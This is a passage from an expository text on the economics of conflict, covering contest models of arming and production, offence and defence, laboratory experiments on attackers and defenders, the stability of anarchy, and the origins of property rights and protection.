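The most important assumption is that both sides turn resources into arms at the same rate, but an economy that is good at making tractors is often good at making tanks. If side 1 were twice as productive at both, each side would again give up one good for each unit of arms, and side 1 would be like a side with 200 units of resources facing one with 100. Each would arm with 75 and consume 75, so side 1 would still lose its advantage but would not fall behind. If its advantage in making arms were larger than its advantage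 in making goods, it would come out ahead. Power in this model therefore depends on *comparative advantage*, meaning how good a side is at fighting relative to producing, compared with its rival.

The result also requires the less productive side to have enough resources to arm as much as it would like. Suppose the more productive side in the last example has 160 units and the other has 40. The less productive side would like 75 units of arms but can make only 40. Its rival arms with 49 and takes 55 percent of the pot, so the richer and more productive side is also more powerful in this case.

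Even when all the conditions hold, a side can gain by becoming more productive. In the example with equal resources, side 1 consumed 50 before its productivity doubled and 62 afterwards. Its rival went from 50 to 88 without improving anything, receiving about three quarters of the total gain. If the improvement had required side 1 to give up the equivalent of 20 goods, side 1 would have rejected it, even though it would have raised the two sides' total consumption by 50 and been worth 100 to side 1 under secure property.

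### When each side needs the other's input

So far, each side's goods have simply added to the other's. But in many kinds of production, inputs are complementary, meaning each makes the other more useful, as seed and ploughs do. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, citing 1997 work by Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos, note that the strong paradox of power need not hold in that case.

To see why, suppose the pot is 2√(X₁X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the resources each side puts into production. Equal contributions give the same output as before, but unequal contributions with the same total give less. Let the sides have 140 and 60, with m = 1. If their outputs added up, each would arm with 50 and consume 50. With complementary inputs, the richer side arms with 59 and consumes 59, while the poorer side arms with 34 and consumes 34.

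The poorer side's input is scarcer, so the last unit of it adds about three times as much to joint output as the last unit of the richer side's. The poorer side therefore gives up more output for each unit it diverts to arming, and it arms less. The two sides no longer end with equal consumption, but the poorer side still improves its relative position, since it starts with less than half of its rival's resources and ends with 57 percent of its rival's consumption.

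Skaperdas's principle holds here too. In general, the ratio of the two sides' arms depends on how much each side's last unit of resources would add to the pot, and the side that could add more has less power. In the additive model, that is the side with the higher β. With complementary inputs, it can be the side with fewer resources, so the principle that equalised rich and poor in the additive model can leave the poorer side with less power.

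### A test in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. Each subject in a pair received an endowment and divided it between production and fighting. The pair then shared their total production according to the ratio form. There was no lottery, so a subject with 40 percent of the fighting effort at m = 1 received 40 percent of the output.

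Abbink, in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, counts 12 treatments. Endowments ranged from equal to very unequal, decisiveness (m) was either 1 or 4, and subjects either kept the same partner throughout or met a new one each round. Depending on the combination, the theory predicted that the poor would catch up completely, catch up in part, stay as far behind as before, or fall further behind. The table of unequal endowments above shows how just those two values of m can produce all of these outcomes.

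Subjects armed somewhat less than the theory predicted, but their choices were much closer to the prediction than to the cooperative outcome, in which both sides would have armed as little as possible. As predicted, they armed more at m = 4 than at m = 1. Under the formula derived earlier, equal sides each put half of their resources into arming at m = 1 and 80 percent at m = 4.

The paradox of power also appeared or failed to appear broadly as the theory predicted. The main exception was among very poor subjects, who generally held back some of their endowment, though the theory often predicted that they would put all of it into fighting.

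Abbink points out that the prediction in these cases was to arm fully, so any mistake would look like restraint. But the other results suggest that not all of the shortfall was error. Arming was further below the prediction when subjects kept the same partner, and further below in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. When one subject armed less than predicted, the partner tended to do so too, which would not happen if their mistakes were independent. Durham and colleagues read this as a sign that some pairs were learning to cooperate, but they stress that self-interested play dominated overall.

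How much the poorer side loses by arming less than the theory predicts depends heavily on decisiveness. In the earlier example, with endowments of 160 and 40, the theory predicts that the poorer side arms with 40. If it arms with 30 instead and the richer side arms as predicted, the poorer side's consumption falls from 49 to about 46 at m = 1, a loss subjects would hardly notice. At m = 4, it falls from 15 to 6.

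Low arming is surprising given the results of rent-seeking experiments, where subjects compete for a fixed prize. Abbink reports that these subjects regularly spend far more than the theory predicts, and cites a suggestion that people take spiteful pleasure in beating others. Money alone cannot explain the difference between the two games in treatments where m = 1, because a pair of subjects then faces the same average payoffs in both, as the algebra above showed.

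One possible explanation is that most rent-seeking games give the whole prize to one contestant by lottery, whereas Durham and colleagues divided the output in proportion. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, combined production with a lottery. Each pair of subjects received five units each, or seven and three, and divided them between defence and a joint fund. The two could then agree on how to split the fund. If they failed to agree, one of them won all of it in a lottery whose odds depended on their defence spending. Most subjects spent more on defence than the theory predicts for people who care only about average winnings.

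Clarke and Sopher found signs of risk aversion in the data, which would fit the earlier calculation that risk aversion increases arming when the winner takes everything. But their experiment differed from the 1998 one in other ways, including the bargaining stage, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the lottery.

Later work supports the prediction that decisiveness favours the rich. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2017), in *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, gave subjects unequal access to productive resources and compared two kinds of contest. In one, a subject's odds of winning depended on relative spending on fighting. In the other, the bigger spender always won, which corresponds to an unlimited m. According to Clarke and Sopher's summary, inequality rose when the bigger spender always won and fell when chance played a part.

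## Defence, offence and fully secure property

In the production model of the last section, each side had one stock of arms, which both protected its own goods and took its rival's. But some defences, such as fences, cannot be used to attack. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim describe actors who start with claims to property and divide their resources among production, fortifications that only protect, and weapons that only take. The actors build the fortifications first and cannot undo them, so each actor knows how well the other's property is defended before deciding whether to put resources into weapons.

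Let H be the owner's defence. In this section, G stands for the attacker's offensive arms alone. The owner keeps the share

$$p = \frac{H}{H + \theta G}$$

and keeps everything if G is zero. The *offence effectiveness* θ measures how much one unit of attack counts against one unit of defence. At θ = 0.25, an attacker needs four units to match one unit of defence. The formula is the ratio form with m = 1 and a built-in advantage for the owner, who would keep 80 percent if both sides had equal arms.

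Weapons only partly determine θ. Grossman also includes legal title and informal respect for claims, since both can make property easier to defend. Garfinkel and Skaperdas remark that the defender typically, but not always, has the advantage. Political scientists call a similar quantity the offence-defence balance. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) extends a model by James Fearon to study how the equilibrium between states changes as that balance shifts.

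### An owner and a thief

A simplified case with one owner and one thief shows how deterrence works. The owner has goods worth Y and builds defence H. The thief, who has nothing worth stealing, sees the defence and then chooses a level of attack G. Each unit of attack or defence uses up the equivalent of one good.

Another unit of attack brings the thief extra goods worth θHY/(H + θG)². This gain is largest for the first unit, when G is zero and the formula reduces to θY/H. If H is at least θY, even the first unit brings in no more than it costs, so the thief stays away. Against a weaker defence, the thief's best attack is

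$$G = \frac{\sqrt{\theta H Y} - H}{\theta}$$

The owner can work this out in advance. Substituting it into the owner's share shows that a defence too weak to deter leaves the owner with a net

$$\sqrt{\frac{HY}{\theta}} - H$$

which rises with H until H reaches Y/(4θ). If θ is at most 1/2, the owner reaches the deterring level, θY, before the gains run out. The owner therefore builds H = θY and no attack comes. If θ is above 1/2, the gains run out first, so the owner builds only Y/(4θ) and accepts some theft. The table shows the results for Y = 100.

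| θ | Defence | Attack | Goods stolen | Owner's net | Owner's net if both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 83 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 33 | 22 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

At θ = 0.25, the owner loses nothing to theft but still spends 25 on defence, so a low crime rate does not show that security requires little spending. Defence spending is the same at θ = 1, but the thief takes half the goods, so property is not necessarily safe when the defence budget is small.

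The last column shows what happens if the thief cannot see the defence before choosing. At θ = 0.25, the owner and the thief each spend 16, and the owner keeps 80 goods and nets 64. Building 25 units of defence would not be an equilibrium here, because an owner who expected no attack would want to cut the defence, and a thief who expected that would attack. When the thief can see the defence, extra units discourage attack. Raising defence from 16 to 20 cuts the attack from 16 to about 9 and raises the owner's net from 64 to 69. Defence deters best when the owner builds it first, where the thief can see it, and cannot easily remove it.

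Moving first does not help at θ = 1, because near 25 units of defence, one unit more or less hardly changes how much the thief spends. Hoffmann (2007), in *The Social Benefit of War*, describes the attacker's response as hump-shaped. An undefended house takes little effort to rob, a moderately defended one takes a serious attack, and a heavily defended one is not worth the trouble. At θ = 1, the thief spends about 17 against a defence of 5, 25 against a defence of 25, and 21 against a defence of 50.

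### Security that costs more than theft

Grossman and Kim describe the relation between economic welfare and the security of property as complex. A two-sided version of the simplified case gives one reason. Suppose two neighbours each have goods worth 100, and each can steal from the other. At θ = 0.25, visible fortifications make both neighbours' property fully secure and leave each with 75. If they chose defence and attack simultaneously, each would spend 16 on defence and 16 on attack, keep 80 goods and steal 20, for a net of 68, which is 7 less than under full security.

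In this example, full security leaves both neighbours worse off than simultaneous choices would once θ rises above about 0.41. At θ = 0.5, full security requires each neighbour to spend 50 on fortifications, which leaves each with 50. If they chose simultaneously, each would spend only 22 on defence and 22 on attack, and would end up with 56. Each would take a third of the other's goods, so the thefts would cancel out. But when each can see the other's fortifications, neither gains by building less, because the other would then attack.

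In Grossman's simultaneous model, each of two agents divides time among guarding a claim, challenging the other's claim and producing goods. In equilibrium, each agent spends as much time challenging as guarding and keeps a share 1/(1 + θ) of the original claim, whatever the size of the claims. If resources and labour matter equally in production and θ is 0.25, each agent spends 12 percent of the time on guarding and the same on challenging. Both end up with as many resources as they started with, but they consume 13 percent less than if they spent all their time producing.

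Grossman assumes θ is less than 1. Otherwise possession would give no advantage, because an agent could do at least as well by giving the claim away and then attacking its new holder.

### Other ways to make attack unprofitable

Property is never fully secure in this simultaneous model, but Grossman observes that most possessions and borders go unchallenged. He considers whether visible defence, repeated dealings, a fixed cost of attacking or help from social institutions could explain this security.

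A large enough fixed cost of attacking would protect even an undefended claim. Grossman doubts that such costs are common enough to explain every case of secure property. But when the owner also builds a visible defence, a small fixed cost can have a large effect. Suppose the thief in the simplified case must spend 9 on tools and travel before attacking. At θ = 0.25, about 12 units of defence now deter the thief, instead of 25. At θ = 1, where the owner previously lost half the goods, 49 units now deter the thief and the owner nets 51 instead of 25. In the original case, the last units of defence only prevented small thefts, which no longer cover the fixed cost.

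Institutions can add directly to an owner's defence. If the owner needs 25 units of defence at θ = 0.25, a patrol that provides the equivalent of 10 leaves the owner only 15 to build, and a patrol that provides 25 leaves none.

Property can also be worth less to a thief than to its owner. If the thief keeps only a fraction χ of what he takes, because the rest breaks or spoils, the defence needed to deter him falls to θχY. The owner then deters him whenever θ is at most 1/(2χ), the same threshold Hoffmann finds in a model with two armed sides. If half of the stolen goods are lost, the owner can profitably deter a thief even at θ = 1.

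So far the thief has had enough resources for any attack worth making. If the thief is poorer, the owner may prefer to tolerate some theft rather than deter it. At θ = 0.25, a thief with only 5 units of resources cannot do much damage. The owner does best to build about 10 units of defence and lose 11 goods. This leaves the owner with 79, compared with 75 under deterrence. If the thief has 10 units, tolerating theft would leave the owner with 71, so deterrence is better.

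Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, model a wealthy family and a family that preys on it over many generations. The wealthy family tolerates the predators while they are relatively poor. With each generation, its property becomes less secure and its productive capital grows more slowly, while the predators become richer by comparison. Eventually a generation of the wealthy family fortifies enough to stop the predation. Its property is secure, but it accumulates capital more slowly than earlier generations that tolerated predation, because fortification takes so many resources.

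Tolerating some predation can even benefit everyone. *Inequality, Predation and Welfare* (Grossman and Kim, 1996) models actors who differ in human capital, meaning their skills and education. If the average endowment is large enough, everyone's consumption is highest when the distribution is unequal and the privileged tolerate some predation by the unprivileged. The result depends on a high average endowment and on the model's assumptions about predation, so it doesn't justify theft in general, but it does show that full security is not the right goal in every case.

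### When neither side arms, or only one does

In Grossman and Kim's model, an owner whose property is fully secure still spends resources on fortifications. In Skaperdas's 1992 model, the two sides contribute to joint output and use the same arms for attack and defence. One or both may stay unarmed.

Whether a side arms depends on its first unit. The ratio form rules out unarmed peace here too, but the logistic form allows it. Under the logistic form, when neither side is armed, a first unit raises a side's share by about k/4. If total output is Y and the unit would have added cᵢ goods to production, side i's own loss is half of those goods. Neither side arms if

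$$\frac{k}{4}\,Y \le \frac{c_i}{2}$$

holds for both. Unarmed peace therefore requires arms that make little difference to the outcome, and sides whose last units of resources add similar amounts to output. If one side contributes much less at the margin, arming is cheap for it.

In the earlier example, each side has 100 units of resources, and productivity is 2 for side 1 and 1 for side 2. Without arms, they produce 300 goods. The condition holds for side 1 if k is at most 0.0133, but for side 2 only if k is at most 0.0067. At k = 0.006, neither side arms and each receives 150 goods. At k = 0.01, side 2 puts about 44 units into arms. Side 1 stays unarmed because it would give up two goods for each unit it put into arms, and the gain in its share would not cover the loss. It receives 100 of the 256 goods produced, and side 2 receives 156.

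The richer side can also be the one that arms. When the sides have 140 and 60 units of complementary inputs, as in another earlier example, the richer side's last unit adds less to output than the poorer side's. At k = 0.01, only the richer side arms. It uses about 25 units and takes 56 percent of the goods.

A side can be unarmed without having secure property. In the example with unequal productivity, side 1 would consume 200 goods if its property were secure, but it receives only 150 when both sides are unarmed and 100 when only side 2 is armed. An observer who saw no fighting and no weapons on side 1 could easily conclude, wrongly, that its property was secure.

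### Arms that serve both purposes

In practice, few forces or tools are purely offensive or purely defensive. Soldiers can guard a border or invade across it, and software that finds security holes is useful to both intruders and defenders. Even a purely protective device can help an attacker by making retaliation less dangerous. If an owner's defence can also threaten the neighbours, building it early may prompt them to arm rather than keep the peace. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

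The difference can have a large effect on consumption. Two neighbours with 100 goods each keep 75 apiece if they can deter each other with visible fortifications at θ = 0.25. In the production model with general-purpose arms and m = 1, two sides with 100 units of resources each consumed 50 apiece. Part of this gap comes from the different order of moves and from the owner's advantage, so it does not measure the loss from dual use alone.

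Hoffmann studies an intermediate case in which two sides arm before dividing a contested resource, and their arms affect how much each receives. Each side then chooses how many of its arms to commit to defence, and can afterwards use the rest to attack the other's share. If θ is no more than 1/(2χ), both sides commit all their arms to defence and neither attacks. Property can therefore be secure even when arms can be used for either attack or defence, provided that each side can commit its arms to defence before the other decides whether to attack.

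But the arms must be sufficient for both jobs. If the resource is 200 and neither war nor theft would destroy any of it, Hoffmann's formula gives each side 50 units of arms when the division cannot be challenged afterwards, and 62.5 when θ = 0.25.

In later work, Grossman asks why states that settle a territorial dispute peacefully usually still fortify the new border. He assumes that a settlement must give both states more than they expect from war, and that their promises not to attack must be credible. Fortifications can wear out or become obsolete, so a border that is secure when the states sign may need further spending to stay secure.

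### Defence that affects the neighbours

An owner who buys defence considers the goods it saves but not its effect on other owners. David de Meza and J. R. Gould showed in 1992 that private enforcement of property rights can therefore be more or less than is socially best.

Owners build too much defence if they compete to divert thieves to each other. Suppose two owners each have goods worth 100, θ is 0.5, and a thief can attack only one of them. The thief chooses the less defended house, so each owner wants slightly more defence than the other. They stop only when both have 50 units, which deters the thief completely and leaves each owner with 50. If they decided together, they would build 12.5 units each. The thief would attack one house and take half its goods, but each owner would keep 62.5 on average. Competition therefore makes each owner spend 37.5 more on defence to prevent an average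 loss of 25.

Owners spend too little on defence if one owner's spending also protects others. Suppose a watchman at the entrance to a valley costs 30 and saves each of two farmers 20. Hiring him would leave the farmers 10 better off in total, but neither would pay for him alone. Hidden alarms can have the same effect, since a burglar who does not know which houses have them has to be wary of every house. Visible defence protects its owner best, but it also shows thieves which neighbour to rob instead.

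In *Producers and Predators*, Grossman finds that the social cost of predation depends on whether producers decide on guarding individually or collectively. Grossman also notes that extending his two-agent model to many agents requires an account of who attacks whom, and suggests that a fixed cost of challenging each claim could provide one.

### Attackers and defenders in the laboratory

De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, describe a contest that separates the two roles. An attacker and a defender receive equal endowments and simultaneously decide how much to spend. If the attacker spends more, he takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise both keep what they have not spent. A unit of attack is as effective as a unit of defence, except that the defender wins ties, and decisiveness is unlimited.

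In equilibrium, both players choose how much to spend at random, with a set probability for each amount, because an opponent could exploit any predictable choice. Across three experiments with 85 attackers and 85 defenders, attackers spent less than defenders on average and more often spent nothing. When attackers did spend, they spent about as much as defenders. Defenders survived 66 percent of the contests.

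De Dreu and Gross attribute the weaker attack partly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. But purely selfish attackers would also spend less often than purely selfish defenders in this game, so a low rate of attack is not enough to establish loss aversion. Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues (2024), in *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict*, calculate that with endowments of 20, attackers should spend 5.0 on average and defenders 7.0. Attackers should spend something in 60 percent of rounds and defenders in 95 percent.

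People also have to organise attacks. In *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, De Dreu, Gross and colleagues divided 276 subjects into groups of three and paired 46 attacking groups with 46 defending ones. Each member had 20 units and decided how much to contribute to the group's fighting fund. In equilibrium, members of both kinds of group would contribute about 10 units, and attackers would win 32 percent of the time. In the experiment, attackers contributed about 2.4 units less than predicted and defenders about 0.9 more, and attackers won 22.5 percent of the time.

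To find out why, De Dreu and colleagues changed the rules within the groups. Letting members fine one another reduced the proportion of attackers who contributed nothing from 23 to 13 percent, but did not make the attacks significantly more successful. Letting members contribute one after another, each seeing the earlier contributions, raised the attackers' success from 20 to 35 percent. Poor coordination therefore seems to have held the attackers back more than unwillingness to contribute. An attacking group wastes its contributions if it falls just short, so its members need to know whether the others will contribute.

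Attackers also lose more often than they win in recorded conflicts. De Dreu and Gross report that only 25 percent of nearly 1,500 militarised disputes ended in favour of the state seeking change, and that fewer than 40 percent of hostile takeover bids succeed. These figures do not measure θ, because attackers choose their targets and the records omit attacks that a strong defence prevented.

The experiments do not test Grossman and Kim's form of deterrence either, because no defender could build defences first and let the attacker see them. In the contest with endowments of 20, a defender who could do this would spend 10 units on defence. The attacker would then need to spend 11 units to win the remaining 10, so he would do better not to attack. The defender would keep 10 for certain, compared with an average of 8 when both choose at the same time.

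Repeated play gave attackers some idea of what to expect from defenders. In an experiment where 35 pairs played 40 rounds, De Dreu and Gross found that attackers tended to spend more when the defender had spent little over the previous three rounds. Attackers who did this more consistently earned more. It therefore helps a defender to look strong and an attacker to look harmless.

Reddmann and colleagues also tested the effect of letting players produce. 62 pairs played the basic contest for 60 rounds, and 59 other pairs could also invest in production. Production yielded 30 units if the investment reached a threshold, set randomly at either 9 or 17. The table shows averages per round, calculated from the study's statistical estimates.

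| | Attacker: spending on conflict | Defender: spending on conflict | Attacker: earnings | Defender: earnings | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without production | 7.9 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.5 | 30% |
| With production | 4.5 | 5.2 | 29.9 | 14.5 | 27% |

Without production, both sides spent more on conflict than the theory predicts. With production, they spent close to the predicted amounts and earned about twice as much, but the earnings gap between attackers and defenders grew from 8 units to 15. Attackers reached the production threshold in 68 percent of rounds and defenders in 59 percent. Defenders tended to produce less in the round after a strong attack, while attackers' production did not depend on how much the defender had spent.

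The option to produce reduced the amounts spent on conflict, but did not significantly reduce how often people attacked or how often attacks succeeded. Only 7 of the 121 pairs spent nothing on conflict in all 60 rounds. However, production was so expensive in this experiment that a defender could rarely afford both a strong defence and the investment needed for production. Reddmann and colleagues' model predicts less spending on attack when production is cheap enough for defenders to afford both, but they did not test that case.

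## When anarchy lasts and when it breaks down

In the production model, a side that lost a fight lost goods but kept the land and labour it needed to arm itself again. In Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, the sides fight over those resources, so one defeat can lead to another, as in the earlier example where two sides bought arms out of their winnings. Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum for survival.

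### A fight over land

A simple version of the model shows where the first condition comes from. Two sides hold 200 units of land between them, and the land supplies all their resources. Side 1 holds a fraction p₁ of it and spends a share f₁ of its resources on arms, so G₁ = 200f₁p₁. It uses the rest to grow goods, all of which it keeps. Side 2 does the same. Each year they fight over the land, and the ratio form determines the new division:

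$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{G_1}{G_2}\right)^m = \left(\frac{f_1\,p_1}{f_2\,p_2}\right)^m$$

A division can last if each side's land pays for just enough arms to hold that land. The same p₁ and p₂ then appear on both sides of the equation, and solving for their ratio gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{f_1}{f_2}\right)^{\frac{m}{1-m}}$$

The exponent is the sum of a chain of effects. A 1 percent lead in arms brings a lead of about m percent in land. That extra land supports m percent more arms, which bring a further m² percent more land, and so on. The sum m + m² + m³ + … equals m/(1 − m) if m is below 1, and otherwise grows without limit.

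Suppose the sides start with equal land and side 1 spends twice as large a share of its resources on arms as side 2. At m = 0.5, side 1's part of the land rises to 59 percent, then 63, then 65, and settles at 67. At m = 0.9, it settles at 99.8 percent. At m = 1, the ratio of side 1's land to side 2's doubles every year and never settles. Above 1, the formula still gives a balance, but an unstable one. At m = 2, the balance holds only if side 1 starts with exactly a quarter as much land as side 2. If it starts with slightly more, it ends up with all the land, and if it starts with slightly less, it ends up with none.

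To find how much the sides arm when m is below 1, assume that each wants the largest possible harvest once the division has settled. When the sides are equal, spending 1 percent more on arms increases a side's land by half of m/(1 − m) percent. It also reduces what the side grows per unit of land by f/(1 − f) percent. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

$$f = \frac{m}{2-m}$$

The table compares this result with the production model for two sides with 100 units of resources each.

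| Decisiveness m | Fight over land: share spent on arms | Fight over land: consumption each | Fight over output: share spent on arms | Fight over output: consumption each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 86 | 20% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67 | 33% | 67 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 40 | 43% | 57 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 18 | 47% | 53 |
| 1 or more | no stable solution | – | 50% or more | 50 or less |

At low decisiveness, the two sides arm less when they fight over land than they do in the production model. Each side keeps everything it grows, so if it grows less it loses the full difference, whereas in the production model it loses only half. At high decisiveness, the rising value of extra land outweighs this effect. The production model has an equilibrium at every m because a side that loses all its goods still starts the next year with 100 units of resources, so its rival's success cannot compound.

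Whether m = 1 is a breaking point therefore depends on what the winner can take. A farmer can plant and fight again after raiders carry off his grain, but not after they occupy his field.

### The survival minimum

More contestants reduce incomes even when the division of land is stable. With n equal contestants on the same 200 units of land, the same reasoning gives

$$f = \frac{m(n-1)}{n-m} \quad\text{and consumption of}\quad \frac{200(1-m)}{n-m}\ \text{each}$$

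| Contestants | Consumption each without fighting | m = 0.5 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 67 | 40 |
| 3 | 67 | 40 | 22 |
| 4 | 50 | 29 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 22 | 12 |
| 8 | 25 | 13 | 7 |

If each contestant needs 25 goods to survive, the land could support eight contestants if none of them fought. When they fight, it supports four at m = 0.5 and two at m = 0.75. If newcomers keep arriving as long as they can make a living, incomes fall towards the 25 needed to survive.

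When too many contestants share the land, losing some can restore the others' incomes, so anarchy may continue with fewer contestants. But at m = 0.9, even two contestants would consume only 18 each, which is below the survival minimum. If one failed to survive, the other would have all the land and nobody to fight. The survival minimum can therefore end anarchy at a decisiveness below 1. In this example, the threshold for two contestants is about 0.86.

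Both conditions assume that each contestant is a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, replaces these single contestants with groups whose members would each prefer to leave the fighting to the others. A mixture of fighting and production is then stable even when m is above 1 and each member needs a high income. As decisiveness rises, this balance gradually becomes easier to upset, with no sudden break. It is also easier to upset when the groups are equal in size.

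Real conflicts give another reason to treat m = 1 with caution. Hwang's estimate of m for seventeenth-century battles, 0.70, would allow a stable anarchy in which two equal states spent 54 percent of their resources on arms. The estimate for the Second World War, 3.42, would rule out stable anarchy, yet many independent states still exist. A battle is a poor guide to the whole struggle for territory, since a defeated army can retreat, find allies or fight better on home ground.

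### Domination, hierarchy and amorphy

When high decisiveness ends anarchy in the simple model, one side ends up holding everything. The winner may rule the losers rather than destroy them, and live partly on what they produce. Hirshleifer gives hierarchy as an example of the more organised systems that can replace anarchy.

Anarchy can also give way to *amorphy* (literally, "absence of form"). Hirshleifer notes that everyday use of the word "anarchy" mixes up two situations that biologists distinguish. He uses "anarchy" only for the first, in which animals hold resources and defend them, as male elephant seals do when they fight over groups of females. He calls the second "amorphy", in which animals consume resources on the move without trying to hold any. Fish in the open sea, for example, do not defend territories because their food does not stay in one place. Amorphy may therefore involve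 less fighting than anarchy.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Boyce and Bruner (2009) model a similar choice. People can hunt and gather, which leaves little for a thief to take, or plant corn and store it. If corn yields no more than gathering, nobody plants it and there is nothing to fight over. As corn becomes more productive, people plant more of it and fight more over it, but they also have more to gain from secure property.

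A more valuable resource can therefore lead to more conflict or to better property rights. Harold Demsetz observed that Algonquian bands in Labrador established rights to beaver ponds once the fur trade made them valuable enough. Boyce and Bruner point out that the discovery of oil in Nigeria increased conflict instead.

Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objects that Hirshleifer's analysis covers only anarchies in which people settle disputes by violence, and argues that not all anarchies are violent. Low decisiveness and adequate incomes are thus conditions for a violent anarchy to last, but do not explain how people might come to respect one another's claims without fighting.

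### Respect for claims without a ruler

In *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights* (Muthoo 2002), two players meet indefinitely. In each period, they choose how much to work, see what the other has produced, and decide whether to fight for it. The winner takes all the loser's goods, and some fights end in a draw. Fighting takes no effort or resources and destroys nothing, and each player's chance of winning is fixed.

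Suppose, for example, that a player who produces y goods gives up leisure worth y²/200 goods. With secure property, each player produces 100 goods, gives up leisure worth 50, and nets 50. Now suppose each has a 40 percent chance of winning a fight. A player can then expect to keep only 60 percent of each additional good, so each produces 60 and nets 42. They do not fight, because each would risk as much as it could gain, but fear of a fight still reduces production by 40 percent.

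The players can do better by respecting each other's goods, on the understanding that any attack ends the arrangement permanently. A player who plans to attack does best to produce 60 goods and then fight for the other's 100, which nets 58 on average. Compared with respecting the arrangement, the attacker gains 8 in that period but loses 8 in every later one. A player therefore does at least as well by respecting the arrangement if the discount factor δ, the weight given to the next period relative to the present, is at least 0.5. Muthoo also derives a lower limit, 0.2 in this example, below which no arrangement of any kind can secure the players' property.

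Both players gain from secure property in this case because they are alike. The common view of anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma, which Muthoo criticises, assumes that everyone would gain from secure property. Suppose one player is productive but weak, and would produce 100 goods under secure property but wins only 10 percent of fights. The other would produce only 20 goods, at a cost of y²/40, but wins half of all fights. Without secure property, the productive player nets 14 and the strong one 33. With it, they would net 50 and 10, so the strong player would refuse it.

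A payment can persuade the strong player not to attack. If the productive player hands over 30 goods per period, the two players net 20 and 40, and both are better off than before. The strong player must still be patient enough not to take the payment and then attack, which here requires a δ of about 0.8. The arrangement is hard to distinguish from tribute, since the weaker player protects their remaining goods by giving the stronger one a regular share.

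Strengthening a player can undermine property rights if the player is weak but support them if it is already dominant. Suppose the players are again equally productive and player 2 wins 20 percent of fights. If player 1 also wins 20 percent, it nets 48 without secure property and would gain by establishing it. If player 1 wins 50 percent, it nets 57 and would rather keep the threat of attack. If it wins 79 percent, it nets less than 49, because player 2 is discouraged from producing and makes only 21 goods.

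The most doubtful premise is that strength requires no resources. The players put no resources into arms, so secure property doesn't free any up, and neither player can secretly prepare for an attack. Muthoo claims that many of the main results still hold if players can invest in fighting skill.

Repeated dealings can support many different rules, so even patient players have to know which one they are supposed to follow. Bös and Kolmar (2000), in *Anarchy, Efficiency, and Redistribution*, argue that a constitution without an outside enforcer works by giving people a common expectation about which rule applies, though it cannot make them keep a rule they would gain by breaking.

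Catherine Hafer's 2006 model explains how people might learn whose claims to respect. Boyce and Bruner describe it as having two ways to produce, only one of which uses a resource that others can steal. People who gain most from the resource, compared with what they could earn without it, are more willing to defend it. As others learn this, conflict declines and the holders end up with property rights in practice.

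Someone who earns 100 with a field and 40 without it has 60 at stake in a fight over it. A challenger who would earn 70 with the field and 50 without it has only 20 at stake, and so will give up sooner. After enough contests, the field is likely to belong to someone who makes good use of it. But this requires others to recognise the holder and learn from earlier fights, which is hard among strangers. A strong motive to defend the field also helps little if the holder is too poor to pay for the defence.

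*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, models a society without contests. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and the stronger can take anything from the weaker without using up any resources. Each person can consume only a limited amount. Suppose three people find 100 loaves and each can use at most 40. The strongest takes 40, the next takes 40 and the weakest gets the remaining 20. This division is stable because the stronger two want no more and the weakest cannot take any from them. It is also Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could get more without someone else getting less.

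People in the jungle waste nothing on arms because everyone already knows who would win each fight. But someone has to bake the loaves before anyone can take them. If the weakest person had to do it, knowing that only 20 would be left, they would probably bake fewer than 100. The result also depends on limited appetites, because the others would get nothing if the strongest person could use all 100 loaves.

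### Protection as a business

People could also try to protect their goods jointly. In Boyce and Bruner's model, each person can invest in guns, which they can use to protect their own goods and take other people's, or in shared security, which protects everyone's goods. If people make all these choices at the same time, nobody contributes to security, because it would make it harder for them to take from others and they would benefit from other people's contributions anyway.

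People contribute resources to security if they can commit them before deciding how much to produce and how much to fight. More security reduces everyone's later incentive to fight. This works only if production is valuable enough relative to the number of people, and even then property may not be fully secure.

Boyce and Bruner find a similar pattern in the California gold rush. The first miners agreed on the size of claims at meetings and helped one another keep claim jumpers away. Between 5,000 and 10,000 miners were there at the end of 1848, and another 40,000 people arrived in 1849. With so many miners, each had more reason to leave enforcement to the others, and the system collapsed. The newcomers also left fewer unclaimed places to go, so free-riding may not fully explain the collapse.

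A lord or king can avoid the free-rider problem by taxing everyone. But anyone strong enough to keep robbers away may also be strong enough to rob the people under protection. A company that guards cash deliveries seldom robs its clients, partly because they can take it to court. People living under anarchy have no court to turn to if their protector robs them.

Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas examine this problem in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (2012). In their model, people can farm or live as bandits. Farmers can protect themselves, organise protection together or come under lords who provide it for profit. Competition between lords can make matters worse, rather than benefiting customers as it normally does in business, because lords compete by fighting over the right to tax.

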